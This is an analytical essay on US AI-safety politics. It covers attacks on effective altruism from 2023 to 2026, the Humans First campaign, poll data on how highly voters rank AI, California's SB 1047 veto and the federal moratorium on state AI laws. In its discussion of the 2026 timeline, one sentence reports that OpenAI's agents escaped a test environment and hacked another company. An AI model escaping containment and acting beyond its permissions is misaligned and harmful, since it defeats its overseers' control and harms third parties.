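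David Sacks attacked both the motives and the funding of AI safety advocates. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. A month later he attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As proof he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought that the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, against 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy answered that it supported nonpartisan work to manage the risks of AI and realise the benefits. The polling is weak evidence for Sacks's claim. His two percentages match those in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which also put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, and grants to Washington think tanks can hardly explain the Dutch figure.

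The label reached the top of the government in September 2026. On 8 September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation in a post saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prominent Democrats and AI executives took up his warning. According to *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, an opponent's account by a conservative investigator who publishes as DataRepublican, right-wing posters on X then suspected a campaign, traced the funding of nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models, and kept coming across effective altruism.

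Within a week the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, compared concern for AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in a post quoted in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). In his view, both let a small enlightened group restrict everybody else for their own good.

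A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the adviser accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring foreigners to citizens and shrimp to families. The mention of shrimp refers to a real part of the movement that gives weight to the suffering of farmed animals. The memo mentions Bankman-Fried but does not connect him with its other charges. It names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the people who built the network.

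By the end of October, a conservative student paper was applying the same frame to the whole debate over slowing AI. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) presented the calls for a slowdown as a premeditated effort by a network of political committees, charities and research groups.

### Who kept their distance

Some people and organisations distanced themselves from the names "AI safety" and "effective altruism". Roel Dobbe, who researches system safety at Delft University of Technology, told Politico in 2023 that he no longer wanted to call his field "AI safety" because it was "a tainted word now". He blamed the effective altruism movement's takeover of the field, not FTX. An organiser of the movement's Dutch branch wrote in an online discussion that friendly organisations had told his group they didn't want a public association with it, because the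 movement's name had become a drawback with the people they depended on, above all in the United States. He would not say which organisations. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* claims that the scandals led many effective altruists to renounce the name while keeping the ideas, but the essay is hostile and gives no count.

Anthropic's leaders have also avoided the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and her brother Dario says he isn't part of the movement. Their ties to it make that distance harder to maintain than it would be for most people. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts that Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy and was once Dario's roommate. Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in the company. The White House memo mentioned Amodei despite the disavowals.

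Amodei had also failed to get a meeting with the president. People at Anthropic asked about one some months before the memo, and White House officials advised against it. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. The remark is consistent with the idea that his reputation limited his access, but Anthropic had also quarrelled with the administration over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for some purposes. Either reason could have been enough to prevent the meeting.

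The evidence from hiring is mixed. The Commerce Department wanted Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher with close ties to effective altruism, for its new AI Safety Institute. His estimate that AI had roughly even odds of wiping out humanity caused a controversy, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, but the institute hired him anyway in April 2024. A few months earlier, members of Congress had objected to a possible research partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the institute.

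Two years after Politico's investigation, congressional offices had not shut out Horizon's fellows. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published by the Washington Examiner in November 2025, reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. The Heritage Foundation, the leading conservative think tank, had also recruited some. These totals cover every year since 2022, so they cannot show whether requests fell after the bad publicity, but they do rule out a general refusal by Republicans. Several offices later hired their fellows full time.

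The scandals removed one large donor but left the largest in place. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed. Compact says that six grantmakers close to the movement gave out $1.25 billion across all causes in 2025. Two biosecurity researchers who doubted the movement's claims would speak to Politico only anonymously, because they feared their organisations would lose grants. Critics who need a funder's money tend to keep quiet, so the public record probably understates how many specialists disliked effective altruism in 2023.

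Effective altruism may be recovering after several hard years. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and so has reason to sound optimistic in public, told AFP in the autumn of 2026 that "we're on an up right now", pointing to attendance at a conference in New York. He also said that the attacks had made people curious (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, AFP, 2026).

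### Humans First

In March 2026 several dozen New Yorkers met in a church hall under the name Humans First to oppose the way large technology companies were imposing AI on the country. They included Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later Humans First became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under a new leader, Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped to organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

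The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Some of Trump's allies therefore wondered whether it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign that hides its real backers. Jordan Schachtel, publisher of The Dossier, accused its founders of repackaging a regulatory programme for conservatives. Kremer replied that the group had separated from the center before she joined, that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years, and that she didn't know who he was. She attributed the break with the left to the two sides' different ways of working.

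Neither side's account settles who had the idea of turning conservative. But the accusation was made against a Trump loyalist who had nothing to do with effective altruism, over money that somebody else had accepted before she arrived. Anyone thinking of joining such a campaign could see that a remote financial link might lead to news stories about them.

On 18 May, more than 60 people loyal to Trump, including Bannon, nevertheless signed the group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful new AI models examined and approved before release, one of the strictest measures AI safety advocates ask for. With Kremer promoting it and focusing mainly on children harmed by chatbots, the proposal won supporters whom a group of effective altruists probably could not have recruited.

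### Whether proposals lost sponsors

It is hard to find evidence that a lawmaker abandoned a bill because its backers had ties to effective altruism. One of the closer cases is Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and an influential voice on AI. In November 2023 an employee of the Future of Life Institute, a group with roots in the movement, urged him to restrict the release of open-source models, which anybody can download and alter. Lieu was noncommittal. He told Politico he believed the people warning of extinction were sincere, but he was unsure the threat was real and wondered why groups with technology money never asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. His doubts were about the argument and the choice of issues. Senator Cory Booker had said something similar that September, and had remarked on the lack of diversity among "tech bros".

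The advocates also had successes during these months. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored the fright in his soul. RAND helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, two weeks after Politico's first report. After a Senate forum that month, Schumer said that experts disagreed about the gravest risks but that Congress could not take the chance of ignoring those risks.

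In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The fellow's background was public when the Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence act. Congress dropped the bill from the final act that December, after the chipmaker Nvidia had lobbied against it. The sponsor of California's SB 1047 had far more visible links to the movement, but many more pressures were involved in that case.

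The damage is easier to see in meetings, names and alliances than in the fate of bills. It may have had little effect on bills, but any effect would be hard to detect. Lawmakers seldom explain why they did not sponsor something, and there is no record of a bill that nobody introduces because lawmakers are embarrassed to be associated with its author.

### Reputation or interest

Companies facing the cost of AI rules had reason to fight the advocates even without FTX, and the Trump administration had its own motives. It argues that a slowdown would give China the lead, and it also worries about a fall in a stock market that AI companies have driven up, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini reads the attacks as an attempt to discredit fear of AI before it leads to legislation. An editorial from The Economist, published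 in India by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, similarly argues that people who want to beat China find it easier to mock the movement than to answer its argument.

An explanation based on these interests and one based on the movement's reputation make different predictions.

| Question | If the movement's reputation caused the hostility | If commercial and political interests caused it | What happened |
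|---|---|---|---|
| When is hostility greatest? | Soon after FTX and the OpenAI crisis, then fading | Whenever binding limits on AI look likely | Scrutiny grew in autumn 2023, after FTX and while the Senate was preparing AI laws; the fiercest attacks came in September 2026, days after calls for a slowdown |
| Who is hostile? | People with nothing to lose from rules, including some who want them | Companies, investors and officials who oppose rules | Both groups |
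| Who escapes? | Advocates without ties to the movement | People with ties who do not get in the critics' way | Trump dismissed fear of AI in general; his allies made Amodei their target, and not Elon Musk |
| What do critics object to? | Fraud, secrecy and cult-like behaviour | Lost speed, cost, and ground given up to China | Both, often in the same speech or article |

The timing favours interests as the explanation, at least for 2026. By then Bankman-Fried had been in prison for years, and nothing new had come out about the OpenAI board that would account for a post from the Defense Department. But the threat of limits on AI had grown. Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, sets out the order of events in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Coxon resigned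 in September, and three days later Amodei published an essay asking for slower development. The administration turned on effective altruism only after that.

The choice of target also suggests that Trump's allies objected less to the movement itself than to Amodei's company and its politics. They targeted Amodei, although Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, also called for slowing down. Musk had once described effective altruism as a "close match" for his own philosophy and had helped to fund the Future of Life Institute, so critics of the movement could easily have attacked him. Amodei's company had clashed with the Pentagon, and Trump's allies regarded its staff as too close to Biden's Democrats.

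Concern about China explains less of the criticism than Sacks suggests. In February 2024 *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, made the opposite accusation against think tanks linked to effective altruism. Many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China, as do Republican hawks such as Banks. A critic concerned only with China would welcome the movement's support for those limits but oppose its efforts to slow AI development. Sacks attacked the movement's funders mainly over regulation.

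Interests don't explain the critics who wanted more regulation, though. Raji feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased and inaccurate systems already in use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that lawmakers were being steered by people whose backing they couldn't see. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND itself, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor its pro-technology opposite, effective accelerationism, was much help to policy. These people had no AI company to protect. They disliked the movement's priorities, its wealth and its discreet entry into Congress, and these complaints seem to have had little to do with FTX.

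The two explanations therefore fit different people. Among researchers, watchdogs and some Democrats, effective altruism's own conduct lost the advocates goodwill they might otherwise have had. Investors and the Trump administration seem to have opposed AI rules first and then used the movement's reputation as an argument. The label probably still helped them. Most Republican voters disagree that safety testing is a burden on industry, and a White House aide can avoid that debate by calling testing the project of a cult that ranks shrimp above families. Nobody has measured how many votes or meetings this won, and the administration would have opposed a slowdown without it.

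### Officials who wanted rules

Most elected officials in the United States take no part in Washington's disputes, and those surveyed were not hostile to AI rules. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 524 county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Chance alone would seldom produce a change of more than 6 points in samples of this size.

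Support for AI regulation rose most among Republican officials, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. In the same period, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues connect the shift with the release of ChatGPT, though they can't exclude other causes. FTX collapsed between the two surveys, in the same month that ChatGPT came out, but support for regulation still rose among officials of both parties.

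The second survey ended before Politico's investigations and the OpenAI crisis, so it cannot measure their effect. Township supervisors are also unlikely to read stories about Senate fellowships. Local officials' exposure to effective altruism is probably closer to that of voters than to that of a senator's staff, which may be why their views moved in the same direction as the public's.

They had little reason to act on those views. Only 30% thought their own government was likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, while 57% thought it unlikely. More than half, 52%, felt too poorly informed to make such decisions.

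## Why a popular rule can be a low priority

Most of those local officials favoured regulating AI but did not expect to act soon. Members of Congress seem to have been in a similar position. Punchbowl News surveyed Capitol Hill while Congress was still debating new money for Ukraine, and most respondents said their member thought it important to prioritise legislation on the risks of AI. Only 13% expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year, while 82% expected it to pass a bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. The aviation bill had a deadline, and travellers would have noticed if Congress missed it, whereas few members can have feared losing their seats over another year without AI regulation.

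### From opinion to pressure

A politician can safely ignore a voter's opinion unless four things are true. The voter must already hold the opinion, rather than form it when a pollster asks. She must rank the issue above most of the others that divide the candidates. She must know where the candidates stand on it. And she must reward or punish them with her vote, money or time.

Many survey answers about AI are non-attitudes, so some of the majority has no real opinion to vote on. Knowing where the candidates stand is harder still. In Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025), a survey of 1,000 registered voters from that December, only 7% put AI among the top five issues that Donald Trump and Republicans in Congress were most focused on, and about 6% did so for Democrats in Congress. Voting records seldom help, because AI bills tend to die in committee or inside larger packages. When senators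 voted on state AI laws in July 2025, the result was 99 to 1, so voters had almost no one to punish.

Polls often ask people what they would do instead of measuring what they do. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports how voters said they would treat a Democrat in Congress who favoured a bill blocking state AI laws. Among Democrats, 61% would be less likely to support that politician, as would 68% of independents. About 15% of each group said they would be more likely to. The campaign group Demand Progress (2025), which opposed such bills, sponsored the poll, and another part of the questionnaire showed respondents the Democrats' claim that the idea was "unpopular". Saying "less likely" also doesn't commit respondents to voting differently. In the general election, the Democrat's opponent would usually be a Republican, whose party was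 pushing the bill, so an angry Democratic voter could punish the member only in a primary or by not voting.

Politicians sometimes heed opinions that voters have barely formed. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators worry about what a challenger could tell voters later. In his account, the risk is greatest when voters can feel an effect, trace it to a government action and see that their own representative contributed to it. A rule on testing advanced AI meets these conditions poorly. Voters won't notice harm that the rule prevents, and if Congress blocks the rule, the harm may come years later or never. Voters can much more easily connect a new data center to a higher electricity bill.

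### What research on opinion and policy has found

*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), by Paul Burstein, reviewed about 30 published studies. Public opinion had some effect on policy in about three-quarters of the estimates, and the effect was large enough to matter in at least a third. The effect was stronger on salient issues and remained when researchers accounted for parties and interest groups. Burstein later argued that estimates like these were too high because researchers rely on polls, which mostly cover prominent issues, so the studies leave out many less prominent issues on which the public has no influence. AI regulation is unusual because pollsters asked about it constantly although few voters ranked it as a high priority. The average result from Burstein's studies therefore probably overstates the public's influence on it.

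In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and law enforcement. Because state samples in national polls are small, they used a statistical model that also uses responses from similar people in other states, then weights the results to match each state's population.

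Lax and Phillips found that policy responded strongly to opinion: a state where 70% of people wanted a law was much more likely to have it than a state where 50% did. But policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. Both can be true if a law needs well over 50% support to pass. Salience was one of the strongest influences on whether policy matched majority opinion, so a little-noticed rule needs a larger majority than a famous one.

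The most pessimistic result comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They gathered 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. For every question they estimated the preferences of middle-income people and of people at the 90th percentile of income, and they recorded which side some 40 powerful interest groups took. The preferences of middle-income people seemed to predict policy when considered alone, but their estimated influence fell to almost nothing once the model included the affluent and the interest groups. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

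Several political scientists have disputed how much the study shows. Omar Bashir (2015) wrote that the model explained little of the variation in outcomes and argued that it was prone to underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans. Using the same data, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. So the study is weak evidence that the rich overrule everybody else. Its finding that popular changes have a low success rate is easier to accept, because the American system makes any change hard. This favored opponents of AI rules in 2025, who mostly needed nothing to happen.

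AI may be one of the cases where the affluent differ from other people, since high-income respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment cared less about safety relative to innovation. They still preferred safety on the whole, so organised interests are probably the greater obstacle.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains how such interests win. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters care about these rules, and in each country the managers' organisations largely got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in power. They won partly by lobbying, but also because they knew more than the officials did and because governments often let informal working groups of business people draft the rules. Executive pay, by contrast,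 made headlines, and politicians had something to gain from taking on business over it.

Culpepper's argument fits AI companies well, because they know far more about their own models than any legislature does. It can also be tested, since it implies that the companies' expertise and access should count for less as more voters notice an issue, even if the companies spend as much as before.

### Background checks on gun sales

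In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, the Senate voted on extending background checks to sales at gun shows and on the internet. About nine in ten Americans supported the idea in polls. The amendment got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In 2022, after a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a more limited law that tightened checks on buyers under 21 but did not require checks on all sales.

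One reason is that a rule's opponents can be more active than its supporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981) found that opponents of gun permits were more likely than supporters to have written a letter or given money over the issue. Another reason is that polls overstated support for background checks. In a 2016 referendum, 52% of Maine voters rejected them for private gun sales. Maine has many gun owners, and opponents had months to shift voters' attention from an appealing idea to the inconveniences of a specific law, much as opponents of SB 1047 tried to do in California.

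Registered voters are about as likely to call AI very important to their vote (44%) as gun policy (45%), according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). But gun policy was very important to 54% of people backing Republican candidates and 40% of those backing Democrats, while for AI the figures were 34% and 54%. The voters who care most about guns tend to belong to the party that opposes new gun laws, while those who care most about AI lean towards the party that is somewhat more supportive of AI rules.

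AI regulation also faces a different kind of opposition from gun control. Millions of gun owners vote, and they can lose something they already have. AI companies and their investors have plenty of money but few votes, so they have to spend money to get the influence that gun owners have through voting. They are easier to counter, because a donor on the other side can match their spending but cannot easily create a mass membership. The parties have also fought over guns for decades, so Republicans and Democrats know where their party stands. They have heard mixed signals on AI, and their positions could still change quickly.

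### Counting the votes

Suppose that in some district 75% of voters favour a safety rule and 15% oppose it, and that 2% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over it. A candidate who backs the rule gains 1.5% of all voters (75% × 2%) and loses 0.75% (15% × 5%), a net gain of 0.75 points. Opponents are two and a half times as likely to switch, but there are five times as many supporters, so she gains as long as supporters switch at more than a fifth of the opponents' rate, which here means more than 1%.

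The councillor with the leaf-blower ban was in a worse position, because her opponents were 32 times as likely to switch as her supporters. If AI rules were like that, politicians would be right to think that siding with the majority loses votes. If they are closer to the 2% and 5% here, there must be another reason why a rule that wins votes doesn't pass.

The 2% comes from multiplying the shares of supporters who meet each condition. In a group of 1,000 voters, 750 would favour the rule. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the government in September 2026. If the same is true of the 750, 120 of them consider it a priority. If half of those know that the candidates disagree about the rule, 60 are left, and if a quarter of those would switch candidates over it, the rule is worth 15 votes, or 2% of the 750. The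 last two fractions are guesses, but a low value for any of the fractions lowers the total. If only one in ten of the 120 knew where the candidates stood, the rule would be worth 3 votes. The opponents, whose trade associations tell them who voted for what, would still take away 7 or 8.

Campaign spending can change the result without changing anyone's opinion of the rule. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Suppose one attacks every candidate who backs the rule, and its advertisements reduce a candidate's support by 1.5 points. She now gains 1.5, loses 0.75 to opponents and loses 1.5 to the advertisements, so backing a rule that three-quarters of her voters want leaves her 0.75 points worse off. The advertisements don't have to mention AI. Attacking her record on taxes, for example, is safer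 than attacking a popular rule.

The committee also doesn't have to spend money in every district. If the candidate thinks there is a 50% chance that it will target her, her expected loss is 0.75 points, which exactly cancels her gain. Fifty candidates can make the same calculation even if the committee has only enough money to target a few of them. How seriously they take the threat depends on what happened to the last candidate who ignored it, so a committee has good reason to choose its first targets carefully and make sure other candidates hear about them.

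Advertising may not be that powerful, however. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Most people vote by party in those elections, and both sides are already advertising. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and far fewer people vote, so the 1.5-point effect is more plausible there. It would be 900 votes in a primary with 60,000 voters.

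Kalla and Broockman found an exception that could help the advocates. Persuasion worked when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify the voters who would object to it. Opposing safety tests for the most powerful AI is unpopular. If supporters' money meant that three-quarters of the 120 voters knew the candidates' positions, rather than half, the rule would be worth 22 or 23 votes in 1,000 instead of 15.

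### How high voters rank AI

The share of voters who treat AI as important ranges from 0% to 81%, depending mainly on whether the question makes them give anything up. In Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters can agree with that without giving anything up, and a plan to protect jobs would appeal to many people who never think about AI.

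The 0% comes from asking people to name an issue in their own words. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters in mid-December for the most important political issue, and fewer than ten gave an answer that it classed as technology, which rounds to 0%. The result was the same a month earlier. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which tracks what Americans call the country's most important problem, shows computers and technology at no more than 1% in any month from April to September 2026, and has no separate line for AI. These questions can miss concern about AI, because a woman who fears that AI will take her job will probably say "jobs", and the pollster will count her under the economy. Guns also got less than 1% from Gallup, although gun policy is politically important.

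Answers show more movement when people can choose several issues from a list. In December 2025, Navigator Research asked voters to pick from 22 issues the five most important for the president and Congress to focus on. AI was picked by 7%, the same share as vaccines and censorship and less than guns (13%) and climate change (16%). Voters picked between four and five issues each, so an even spread would have given each issue about 21%.

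By September 2026 Boudreau put the share who made AI a priority at 16%, a 9-point rise that more than doubled the earlier figure. Chance can produce a difference of nearly 3 points between polls of this size at these levels, so the rise is real. Salience grew more than support. Over roughly the same period, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose six points, to 66%, according to Navigator Research. In October Navigator still described AI as secondary to inflation and the economy.

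| Survey | Date | What people were doing | Result for AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service | Nov and Dec 2025 | Naming the most important issue in their own words | Technology 0%, 0% | Economy 44%, 36% |
| Navigator Research | 4–8 Dec 2025 | Choosing up to five priorities out of 22 | 7% | Inflation 57%, guns 13% |
| Boudreau | Sept 2026 | Choosing priorities for the president and Congress | 16% | Well behind the cost of living and jobs |
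| Gallup | Apr–Sept 2026 | Naming the most important problem in their own words | Computers and technology 1% at most | Guns under 1% |
| Pew Research Center | Published 8 Oct 2026 | Rating 16 issues one by one | 44% "very important" to their vote | Economy 84%, gun policy 45% |
| AP | 8–12 Oct 2026 | Rating goals for the next Congress one by one | New AI laws, about 40% | Cost of living, about 80% |

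In Pew's survey, 44% of voters called AI very important, but they could say the same of as many of the 16 issues as they liked, and on average they did so for about eight. AI ranked eleventh. In AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be among Congress's highest priorities, roughly as many as wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration. Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities* reports 68% for ending the war with Iran and 47% for reducing the budget deficit.

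Polls differ on whether AI has overtaken older issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm. Navigator's December survey put it behind all three, though only a point behind abortion. Pew's October figures for AI, guns, abortion and the environment are all between 41% and 46%, too close to rank them with much confidence. But Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues, though it reported that AI was rising fastest. AI is in the lower half of the Navigator, Pew and Blue Rose lists.

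The rise seems to be recent. Rethink Priorities' *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* reports that when researchers repeated the 2024 ratings of various causes in the spring of 2025, none had changed significantly, despite the presidential election in between. Pew's measure of concern about AI had also been flat since the summer of 2023. So a politician who treated AI as a minor issue was judging voters' priorities correctly through 2025, but would have been somewhat out of date by the autumn of 2026.

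### Jobs, data centers and the most advanced systems

A voter who picks "artificial intelligence" from a list may be thinking of layoffs, electricity bills, her child's chatbot or the loss of human control over machines, and the lists don't separate these concerns. Blue Rose describes AI mainly as part of the cost-of-living problem, and reports that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the loss of whole industries. Boudreau found that most Americans wanted to slow or stop the construction of data centers, at a time of concern about energy and water. AP's question about new AI laws comes closest to the advocates' subject, but it also covers laws against fake nude images.

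None of these questions measures how much voters care about safety rules for the most advanced systems. The AI Policy Institute asked about such rules in June 2026 and found 78% in favor and 8% against, but that question measured support, not priority. The other surveys suggest an upper limit. If 16% of Americans put AI of any kind among their priorities, the share who had advanced systems in mind was almost certainly smaller, unless many people think of the danger as a national security issue instead.

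Data centers are an example of a more complete chain. A voter can see the site, and local officials vote on the permit. Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centers nearby (43% "a lot" and 18% a little), while 8% liked them. Even among people backing Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders, 14% liked them and 42% were indifferent. Pew asked about the politician and not just the policy, so the result is a better sign of pressure than any poll on safety testing. But Pew didn't ask whether anyone would change their vote.

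Advocates could try to turn this general unease into support for their own rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for engaging the public on AI's risks, on the grounds that policymakers respond to public demand and that how high people rank an issue among their problems affects its importance in policy. As the title suggests, this means talking less about extinction and more about harms that people can picture. Legislators who face voters angry about AI may well look for a popular AI bill to support, and safety testing is popular in both parties. The press will also pay more attention to AI, which by Culpepper's argument should make it harder for companies to shape the rules in private.

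But legislators can also answer each complaint separately. They can act on AI by refusing a permit for a data center, making its owner pay for new power lines or setting a minimum age for chatbots, none of which would require a company to test its most powerful model. Concern about AI also rises with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, according to the AI Policy Institute. That should help the advocates, because older Americans are much more likely to vote in midterm elections. The party gap hurts them in Republican districts. Most voters there say they want safety rules, but in Pew's list, people backing Republican candidates put AI twelfth of 16 issues, 20 points behind gun policy and 30 behind violent crime.

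## How support fared in the legislative fights of 2024 and 2025

Politicians can usually ignore a majority if few voters would act on the issue. In two fights where pollsters measured opinion before officials decided, the majority got its way only when it opposed a change. Californians mostly favoured SB 1047 after reading arguments from both sides, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Most American voters opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025.

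### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ calculations to train. It also covered versions that somebody else had spent at least $10 million adapting, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to run safety tests, give their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power for training.

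*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry against the bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) notes that OpenAI opposed it. The state's Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi did too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk endorsed it on X even though he owned an AI company. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). That was eight more than the 41 votes needed to pass a bill in the 80-seat chamber, but five short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

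Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. He also objected that large models would face strict standards even for trivial uses. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and took account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

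The objection has some force, but the size threshold had a purpose. Nobody knows in advance how customers will use a general-purpose model, so a rule based on use comes too late when the danger lies in the model's abilities. The threshold also spared small companies. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". But extending the duties to smaller models, as Newsom's first complaint seems to require, would have cost those entrepreneurs far more than SB 1047 would have.

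The formal case against the bill did not rely on its ties to effective altruism, although Politico's investigations and Marc Andreessen's talk of a cult had given opponents plenty of material. The published questions in the Chamber's poll did not mention FTX or effective altruism, and Newsom did not mention the movement in his public letter. He called the bill well-intentioned and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Governors don't put every reason in a public letter, so the association may have mattered in private conversations, but opponents had an argument about jobs and innovation that worked without it.

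Newsom's veto message doesn't mention polls either. Veto messages seldom do, but there are other reasons to think that polls put little pressure on him. With rival polls available, each side could show him a result in its favor. He was also in his second term and could not run for governor again. Near the top of his message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

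Newsom also listed the smaller AI bills he had been signing, more than a dozen in 30 days, on known risks such as deepfakes. A Californian who wanted "something done about AI" could be satisfied with that list. Voters did not care enough about the difference between a law on deepfakes and a law on catastrophic risks for a governor to worry about it.

### The ten-year moratorium

Preemption is the use of a federal law or rule to prevent states from making or enforcing their own. In May 2025, House Republicans added a broad preemption measure to President Trump's tax and spending bill, a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The House narrowly passed the bill on 22 May. Most voters were unaware that the moratorium was in it, according to *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) by the Institute for Family Studies, a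 conservative think tank that opposed the measure.

The moratorium was harder to stop because it was in a "reconciliation" bill, which needs a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. Such bills are supposed to contain only budget matters, so Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal money for internet infrastructure. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on such rules, let it stay. By the end, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Senate Democrats had 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to block the moratorium.

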